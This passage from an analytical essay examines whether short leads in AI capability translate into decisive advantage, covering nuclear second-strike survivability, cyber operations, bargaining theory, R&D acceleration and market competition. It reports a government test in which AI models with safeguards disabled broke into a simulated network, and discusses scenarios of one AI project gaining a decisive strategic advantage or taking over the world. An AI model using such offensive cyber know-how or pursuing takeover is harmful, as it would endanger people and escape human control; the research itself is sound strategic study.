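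Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He proposes using a large constellation of radar satellites to detect the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, laser satellites to search the top 200 metres of water, and underwater drones to follow any submarines found. Wakes show up only in certain conditions and only if the submarine is moving, lasers need clear weather, and today's drones have trouble operating alone. Pimpale expects AI to fill these gaps by making enough satellites and drones affordable in the 2030s. Sanchez's conclusion does not rule this out, because it concerns the near term.

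### Mobile missiles and missile defence

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to finding the trucks in satellite images, because intelligence agencies have more images than analysts can examine and plenty of pictures of the trucks from military parades. An attacker that knows only roughly where a truck is can still destroy it by hitting the whole area with nuclear weapons.

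That area grows with the square of how far the truck can drive before the warhead arrives. On open ground, a truck at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes. If AI cut that time to five minutes, the area would shrink to 35 square kilometres, but doubling the truck's speed would restore it to 140. Defenders can also hang nets over roads and build decoy trucks, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

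Missile defence is harder still, because interceptors must tell warheads from decoys and hit targets that fly at about 20 times the speed of sound, within roughly half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy cited an estimate that an American system would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's, which is consistent with small arsenals being easier to stop than large ones. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, and Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

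Pimpale replies that most of these obstacles are expensive rather than impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country that relies on missile defence has to outspend its rival ten to one. If an interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage instead. But that would require a hundredfold fall in cost, and the tenfold fall he predicts would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

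Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to derive from his figures. Research, development and administration make up about 50–70% of spending at two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from production, which includes some desk work but also materials, parts and welding.

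The sceptics' arguments mostly assume that defenders have time to respond. Nets and decoys take weeks or months to produce, but new submarines take years. If AI compressed a century of military science into a decade, a rival's forces could be exposed before replacements were ready. Lalwani agreed that a sudden leap in AI could change her conclusions. But the attacker would also have to build tens of thousands of interceptors or a worldwide network of sensors, which would be hard to hide.

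A country could also decide to accept some losses. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might survive. He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which also keeps the victor's losses low. An AI leader might achieve a decisive advantage and still lose several cities in winning. Present evidence gives little reason to expect that AI will eliminate a large power's second-strike capability in the next few years. Over ten or fifteen years the question is open, and small arsenals are in more danger than large ones.

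### Cyber operations

An attacker that could not find its rival's weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

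A model can go from never succeeding to always succeeding with a smaller improvement in skill. In the 100-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from 0.6% to 90%. In real break-ins, a model can often retry a failed step, so one failure need not end the attempt, but the same effect probably explains part of the difference.

AISI's conditions favoured the attacker. The network was small and had automated protection but no human or AI security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models access to internal services they should have had to reach on their own. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive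 Capabilities*, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team.

A wartime attacker would need much more reliability than the test demonstrated. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in 12 consecutive attempts about 5% of the time, but it would have only an 8% chance of breaking into ten such networks without a failure. America's nuclear command system alone has more than 150 component systems. An attacker would not need to disable all of them, but it could not practise on the real ones, and a detected intrusion might itself start a war.

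Preventing a government from ordering a nuclear strike may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that, for this reason, a cyberattack might be most useful for delaying retaliation while other forces hunted submarines and trucks.

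Conventional forces also depend on networks, and few of them have as much redundancy as a nuclear system. Fearon thinks that an AI able to clear its own side's networks of intruders while disabling the enemy's could give that side a large advantage, at least briefly. If both sides had such an AI, neither could be sure that its systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

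### What superiority buys without a war

A lead can also pay off if the weaker side makes concessions to avoid a war. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the standard model. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The leader would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting would cost it $a$ and its rival $b$. The leader expects $100p - a$ from a war and the rival expects $100(1-p) - b$, so both prefer any settlement that gives the leader a share $x$ with

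$$100p - a \le x \le 100p + b.$$

If each side would lose 10 by going to war and the chances of winning are even, the leader's share of a settlement can be anything from 40 to 60 out of 100. If its chance of winning rises to 60%, the range moves to between 50 and 70. The terms of a settlement follow the chance of winning, so they change with relative military strength in the same way as the contest success function.

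Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) also accounts for how the prize is already divided. A side can credibly threaten war only if it expects more from fighting than it already has. If both sides know each other's strength, the rival then concedes just enough to prevent a war. Suppose the two sides now hold 50 each and war costs the leader 10. The leader cannot credibly threaten war until its chance of winning passes 60%. With the earlier figures, in which each month of lead adds 2% to an army's strength and $m = 10$, that takes about two months. The rival concedes 4 to a lead of three months, 17 to six months and 26 to nine months. The successive three-month gains are 4, 12 and 9, whereas the chance of winning rises by less each time. In this model, the costs of war create a small threshold, and returns to a lead increase for a stretch as the leader crosses it.

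Nuclear weapons raise that threshold so high that no change in $p$ can cross it. If each side would lose 2,000 in a war, the formula allows any division of the prize from 0 to 100, whatever the value of $p$. The conventional balance no longer determines the terms, which is why the outcome of Fearon's auction depends on how much each side cares about the prize.

Bargaining can also fail when a side overestimates its chance of winning a war. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, each believes it has a 70% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Both will demand at least 60, so no division can satisfy them. AI may make such mistakes more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a country could enter a confrontation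 without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how war can break out even when both sides know the odds. If power is about to shift far and fast, the declining side may do better by fighting now than by accepting worse terms later, because the rising side cannot commit to being generous once it is stronger. In the example with costs of 10, the weaker side can expect 40 from an immediate war, so it fights if it believes its rival will soon be able to leave it with much less. A step payoff creates this kind of shift, and one possible response is to attack the rival's AI projects before they reach the threshold. Rendall and colleagues warn that even groundless worries about a first strike could make countries quicker to fire in a crisis.

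### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Political scientists disagree about whether a larger nuclear arsenal brings concessions when the other side can still retaliate. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), studied 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001 (52 observations). The side with more warheads achieved its aims in a little over half of its crises, and the side with fewer in less than a fifth. The relationship remained after Kroenig adjusted for other influences. He reasons that a country with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a slightly higher risk of one, which makes its opponent more likely to back down.

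Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), published in the same issue of *International Organization*. They collected more than 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one country demanded that another change its behaviour. Countries with nuclear weapons got their way about 20% of the time, and those without them about 32%. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made threats more effective. They argue that these weapons are a poor way to seize anything, and that using them would have such serious consequences for the attacker that opponents doubt the threat.

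Kroenig counts a country as successful if it kept what it already had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change. Nuclear superiority could help a country keep what it has without helping it take anything new. Kroenig's sample is smaller than it looks because it counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and some crises supply several pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but most of them do not involve a larger nuclear arsenal facing a smaller one. Both studies have the problem that governments choose when to make threats.

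In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States and withdrew its missiles from Cuba, which fits Kroenig's theory. But Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later put the US advantage at about 17 to 1 and said it had not been decisive, because even a few Soviet warheads hitting the United States would have been a catastrophe. The United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba and, in a secret part of the deal, agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

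Below the threshold at which a rival loses its second strike, the payoff to a nuclear lead rises gently if Kroenig is right and is nearly flat if Sechser and Fuhrmann are. Neither dataset provides much evidence about the jump in payoff at the threshold, because few of the crises involved a country that could confidently have disarmed a nuclear opponent. The nearest historical case is the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons but still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs then, too few to be sure of winning a war against the Soviet army, so its monopoly may also have fallen short of the threshold.

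## How a lead in time grows or shrinks

The value of a lead in time depends on how fast the technology is improving. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and leads in AI today last only months, but AI can improve a great deal in a few months.

If the follower takes the same path as the leader $\tau$ months later, and capability doubles every $d$ months, the leader has $2^{\tau/d}$ times the follower's capability.

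| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.78 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 3.17 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 10.1 | 4,096 |

The middle speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI's time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A model with 1.78 times another's time horizon won't necessarily make an army 1.78 times as strong, because military strength also depends on the later steps that turn capability into value.

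Each extra month of lead adds more to the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's than the month before. At the middle speed, the first three months add 0.78 to the ratio, the next three add 1.39, and the three after that add 2.48. But the logarithm of the ratio rises by the same amount each month, so if strength is proportional to capability, each extra month still adds less to the leader's chance of winning under the ratio form.

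When growth is steady, a lead of fixed length in time is also a fixed ratio of capability. If capability doubles every year and the leader is three months ahead, the leader might have 119 units when the follower has 100. Four years later they have about 1,903 and 1,600. The gap has grown from 19 units to 303, but the ratio is still 1.19. Under the ratio form with $m = 10$, the leader's chance of winning is 85% at both dates. Under the logistic form with $k = 0.04$, which uses the difference, it rises from 68% to almost 100%. Whether steady growth makes a lead more valuable therefore depends on which formula describes war better.

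For any path that both sides follow, the logarithm of the ratio is the average growth rate over the lead, $\bar g$, times the length of the lead:

$$\ln\frac{C_{\text{leader}}}{C_{\text{follower}}} = \bar g\,\tau.$$

The ratio can widen in only two ways: growth speeds up, or the leader gains time.

### When growth speeds up

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so capability would become infinite at some date $T$. It follows the curve $C(t) = A/(T-t)$, where $A$ is a constant. If the follower is $\tau$ months behind on the same curve, the ratio is

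$$\frac{C_{\text{leader}}}{C_{\text{follower}}} = 1 + \frac{\tau}{T-t}.$$

With a three-month lead, the ratio changes as follows.

| Months until the leader's end point | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| ¼ | 13 |

The leader's advantage grows without limit even though the follower never falls further behind in time. Nearly all of that growth comes in the last few months.

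No real technology becomes infinitely capable, and once growth stops, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks again. Suppose growth stops when capability reaches 100 times its level two years before the end point. The leader reaches that ceiling about a week before the end point, when it has 13.5 times the follower's capability. Three months later the follower reaches the same ceiling and the ratio is 1. The value of the lead then depends only on what the leader did with it in those three months. That might be a great deal if the leader could disarm its rival in that time, but very little if it needed two years to build the weapons.

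### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress is gradual. Many people who expect gradual progress think this is ruled out because several rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one AI project could take over the world at more than 30%.

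He thinks that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of 1910, which corresponds to a 90% chance of winning. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed for the same effect should shrink to between 3 and 0.3 years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

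In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use public ideas, but each also hoards private ones. The project with the most private ideas therefore stays ahead, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, since companies would still consist of people. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

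He imagined the lead narrowing to six months and equated that with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, which is too high. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious mistake, described in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90-idea lead shrinks to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 ideas that its rival lacks.

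The error affects his conclusion because he counted the speed-up twice. Growth rises tenfold and the lead shrinks to a tenth of its length, so $\bar g\,\tau$ is unchanged. A three-year lead from before the speed-up still equals three years of progress at the old rate, rather than 30.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves to identical cars that accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they still reach the motorway three seconds apart. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the leading project gets 90% of its new discoveries from public research and makes the rest itself, the wind provides most of the acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

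He concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely when progress is spread across many projects, which he called close to the opposite of his original conclusion. But he thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably be enough for one company to gain such an advantage. He also still considered a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods, because leaks would not speed up as much as research. When a reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he agreed that this could be the better model but had no data to test it.

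The share of progress that the leader makes in-house thus matters more than whether progress is gradual. That share could now be rising, if the leading companies' own AI systems do more of their research and the companies keep the results secret. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote in late 2026 that he expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI improves AI ever faster. If one company did most of the relevant work during such an explosion, it would get most of the speed-up, and much of his original argument would stand.

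### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson made an economic version of the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include machines that can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then use its output to build robots and computers, which would serve as extra workers and produce more output. He expects this loop to make growth hyperbolic, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

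In his model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output $Y$:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}.$$

Suppose two countries that do not trade produce 60% and 40% of the world's output, and that the larger initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 6.7%. After five years the larger country has 67% of the total, after nine years 86%, and after nine years and eleven months about 98 or 99%. The smaller country is always exactly five years behind, but growth accelerates, so the same five years make a larger and larger difference in output.

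Large economies do not generally grow faster than small ones today, partly because technology and goods cross borders. Davidson argues that if countries trade freely, the larger trading bloc grows faster. A country with a quarter of the world's output would therefore grow more slowly than a bloc of all the others, and would need more than half to outgrow it.

The United States now produces about 25% of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. He probably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would give 73%. But Britain started from a small share, which is easier to multiply than a large one. His alternative, in which the United States forms a bloc with its allies, is more plausible, since together they already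 produce more than half of world output.

The bloc would then have to do without everyone else's goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example, and Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its former level. The larger side would keep its share, and he thinks a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice. In his own equation, however, the length of the delay depends on when the break happens. A country with a third of its former output grows a third as fast, so the time left until its end point triples. A break one month before the end point adds two months and a break ten years before it adds twenty years, unless the country can rebuild its lost industries faster than the equation allows.

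He finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might show German workers how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but doing so would reduce the country's income.

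Davidson therefore thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group doing this after seizing power in a coup, or America and its allies doing it by extending their export controls on chips. Members of such a bloc might hesitate, because 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the other 25.

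A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would become easier once AI systems do the research, because no humans would need to know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. In the commenter's view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone, provided that others did not attack or embargo it. This argument addresses leaks better than it addresses sales, since a robot sold to Germany could still be taken apart and studied there.

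A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to seize resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would stay ahead even after its rivals copied all its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

A single company faces greater obstacles. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machinery doubled every month, it would pass the rest of the world in nine months. But he estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought.

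### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Both arguments depend on progress accelerating, and the most direct evidence that AI is causing this comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there in 2026 examining internal test scores, computing use and staff surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

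METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if AI is not speeding up research.

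Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. This drop could mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead of its rivals, or that it had started from an unusually slow period. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Critics quoted by Mother Jones also worry that METR depends on the company's cooperation.

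Doubling the speed of research does not by itself lengthen a lead in time. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and each doubles its speed when its AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and makes six months of progress, measured at the old speed, in the three months before its rival reaches it. Both then move at double speed, so the rival needs three months to cover that gap, and the lead is still three months. If the rival never speeds up, the leader pulls further ahead each month by a month of old-speed progress.

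For a true explosion, each improvement must also make the next one come sooner. Rodriguez describes this loop, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A better model does more of the research, so its successor arrives earlier and does more still. But discoveries may also get harder. If each doubling of capability makes research 40% faster but the next doubling takes 30% more work, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the tenth takes about six. If each doubling makes research only 20% faster, the next takes 8% longer.

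AI is much better at some parts of research than at others. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

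AI agents are improving quickly at real research work at OpenAI, but large gaps remain in what they can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code to run models for users. Naam finds a gap between performance on benchmarks and in daily work in both Google's and OpenAI's internal data.

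### Computing power and experiments

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Models improved only about twice as fast. The employees may have exaggerated, but even if they were right, their productivity would rise more than the pace of model improvement, because some parts of research do not speed up.

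Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The whole project then takes

$$0.45 + \frac{0.55}{12} \approx 0.50$$

of the original time, so it runs twice as fast. If AI did its 55% instantly, the project would run only 2.2 times as fast. Further improvements in the same tasks bring almost nothing, and the slow part becomes a bottleneck.

Experiments probably make up much of the slow part. A researcher with a new training idea needs chips to test it, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips can think of more experiments than they can run, so they can learn faster only by choosing better experiments or getting the same information from smaller ones.

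OpenAI's researchers seem to value computing power highly. To keep the best coding agents for three months, they said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

METR saw no evidence that computing power, experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and they were not confident in their final assessment, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. For now, the evidence supports a substantial speed-up better than it supports hyperbolic growth, because a single doubling of speed is consistent with both a feedback loop that lasts and one that soon slows down.

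### How followers catch up

Companies can help rivals catch up by publishing their ideas. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that researchers posted nearly 45,000 AI papers on the main preprint server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. Even an announcement can help rivals. Davidson thinks they found OpenAI's o1 much easier to reproduce after the company published a graph showing that the model performed better with more computing power at the time of use.

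Rivals can also learn from a developer's product. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, so any company that sells access to its model also supplies some of the material needed to imitate it. A rival that steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) gets all of the model's abilities immediately.

A thief that steals the best model once a year and cannot improve it is still six months behind on average. At a six-month lag, the leader's model is 1.41 times as capable if capability doubles yearly, and 3.17 times as capable if it doubles every 3.6 months. The same applies to any follower that copies after a fixed delay, so faster progress widens the ratio unless the delay shortens too.

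Copying may well speed up, since an AI that writes research code can also reconstruct a rival's method from a paper. Kokotajlo expected human spying to remain slow, but an AI that can break into computers could steal much faster. Companies have started to publish less, as Kokotajlo's model predicts. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly because the details might give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

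Followers need chips as well as ideas. Dotterrer compares AI with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have built even though the physics has been in textbooks for decades. He thinks chips are much harder to restrict than enriched uranium, because companies sell them worldwide. Still, the big American technology companies spend about five times as much on AI infrastructure as their Chinese counterparts.

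Better algorithms partly make up for fewer chips. Dotterrer says that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's present performance in about a year and a half without buying another chip. Sharing better algorithms therefore limits how long a lead in computing power lasts, although the rival also keeps improving.

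Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that three uncertainties should shape American strategy: whether superintelligence is possible, whether China is racing for it, and how easy it is to catch up. If catching up is easy, a company that reaches a breakthrough first may never recover its costs. A government might still want to be first if it feared what a rival could do before everyone else caught up.

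### The gaps in late 2026

Dotterrer writes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only about three months behind the best models, and that frontier abilities reach consumer-grade hardware within a year. ChinaTalk estimates China's lag at six to seven months.

If capability doubled every 3.6 months, a three-month lead would mean a capability ratio of 1.8, and a lead of six and a half months would mean a ratio of 3.5. These conversions are rough, because METR's doubling time comes mostly from software tasks and may not hold for other abilities. At that pace, an error of three or four months in measuring a lead would change the ratio by a factor of about two.

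A gap measured on public models also leaves out the models that companies have not released. METR based its findings at Anthropic partly on three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. If every laboratory holds back its best model for a while, the real gap is

$$\text{real gap} = \text{public gap} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}.$$

Suppose the public gap is three months, the leader keeps its best model private for four months, and the follower releases its own after one month. The real gap is then six months, and the ratio at METR's pace is 3.2, not the 1.8 implied by the public gap. If the leader later extends its delay to eight months while the public gap shrinks to two, the follower appears to be catching up even though the real gap has grown to nine months.

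Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the recent acceleration is visible only when unreleased internal models are counted. He also says AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as ordinary customers do. A company could therefore be further ahead in research than even its best model suggests.

Holding back a model also protects a lead, because rivals cannot distil outputs they never see. But the company gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. Government funding could replace that revenue, which is one reason a national lead might last longer than a commercial one. Christiano doubted that a single company could pull decisively ahead, but accepted that a major world power might.

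### Copying a weapon

A follower that obtains the leader's AI still has to build the weapons the AI helped to design. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build its own versions of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. China had much more trouble matching America's F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Blueprints do not contain everything engineers learn by testing and correcting a design, and a country also needs suppliers and factories that can work to the required precision.

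AI could weaken this argument. If a model helped to design an engine and learned from the test results, some of the knowledge that used to exist only in engineers' heads would be in the model's weights, where a thief could copy it. A follower with an equally good AI might also rediscover the missing steps. In either case, the follower would still have to obtain the alloys, machine tools and test ranges, so building the engine would take longer than copying the model.

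The leader also needs time to build its weapons. If both countries need ten years to build a weapon and the follower gets the same AI three months after the leader, the leader may field the weapon only three months earlier. Its lead in weapons becomes much longer than its lead in AI only if the follower's factories are slower, or if the leader's AI improves its factories before the follower's AI can do the same.

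## Markets for AI: what a small edge in quality earns

A company can start selling a better AI model within days of finishing it, without building a factory. A lead too short for developing a weapon may therefore still earn a lot of money. Economists have two standard models of how a slightly better product can earn far more than its nearest rival. One depends on how many customers the best supplier can serve, and the other on how low the runner-up can set its price.

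### Superstars

Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) tried to explain why a few performers earn most of the money in their fields. Listeners don't accept several mediocre concerts in place of one great one. Recordings also let the best singer reach millions of people for little more than it costs to reach thousands. The best singer therefore gets a higher price and more customers, and earnings are the product of the two.

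Suppose an AI writes a report worth $100 to a buyer, who spends $80 worth of time on instructions and checking. The buyer will pay up to $20 for it. If the AI gets 10% better, the report is worth $110 and the buyer will pay up to $30, which is 50% more. Suppose also that each additional million customers raises the cost of serving one more by $1. The company selling the reports then grows until that cost equals the price.

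| Improvement | Price | Customers | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | 20 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $30 | 30 million | $900 million | $450 million |
| 20% | $40 | 40 million | $1,600 million | $800 million |

The first 10% gain in quality adds $250 million to profit and the second adds $350 million, so returns to quality increase. The price rises by the same amount each time, and the second gain is larger only because the company also serves more customers. If the company had only enough chips for 20 million customers, its revenue would rise in equal steps, from $400 million to $600 million to $800 million. *Substitution and superstars* (Perri, 2014) makes the same point about Rosen's model, in which earnings are convex because more talented people produce more.

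*A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) shows that earnings can be convex in quality, and a few firms can take most of a market's earnings, even where small differences in quality bring only small differences in earnings. Rosen conjectured that variety among buyers would shift earnings further towards the top, but *Prices for superstars can flatten out* (2011) disputes this.

Rosen's assumption about quantity and quality only partly holds for AI. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If a computer can check the answers for almost nothing, a buyer may be happy with more attempts from a worse model. If an expert has to read all ten answers, the better model is worth much more.

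### The kink at parity

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described what happens when companies with identical products compete on price. Suppose A and B both sell an AI service that costs $1 a task to run and is worth $10 to users. If A charges $1.50, B can take every customer by charging $1.49. The undercutting stops only at $1, where neither makes a profit.

Now suppose A's service becomes 1% better, so that it is worth $10.10. A can charge just under $1.10 and still win every customer, because B loses money below $1. The table shows the monthly result for a market of a million tasks.

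| A's edge | A's price | A's revenue | A's profit | Users' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.5 million | $0 | $9 million |
| 1% | $1.10 | $1.1 million | $0.1 million | $9 million |
| 10% | $2.00 | $2 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| 20% | $3.00 | $3 million | $2 million | $9 million |

The first 1% of A's lead in quality more than doubles its revenue but earns it only $0.1 million in profit. A's profit equals the difference in value between the two services when A is ahead, and is zero when A is behind or level. The payoff is therefore convex overall, with a kink at parity, but once A is ahead, each further step of the same size adds the same profit.

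How much users benefit depends on the quality of the second-best service. When the value of A's service rises from $10 to $12, users are no better off, because A raises its price by the same $2. If the value of B's service then rises to $11, users gain $1 million a month, A loses $1 million a month, and B still earns nothing.

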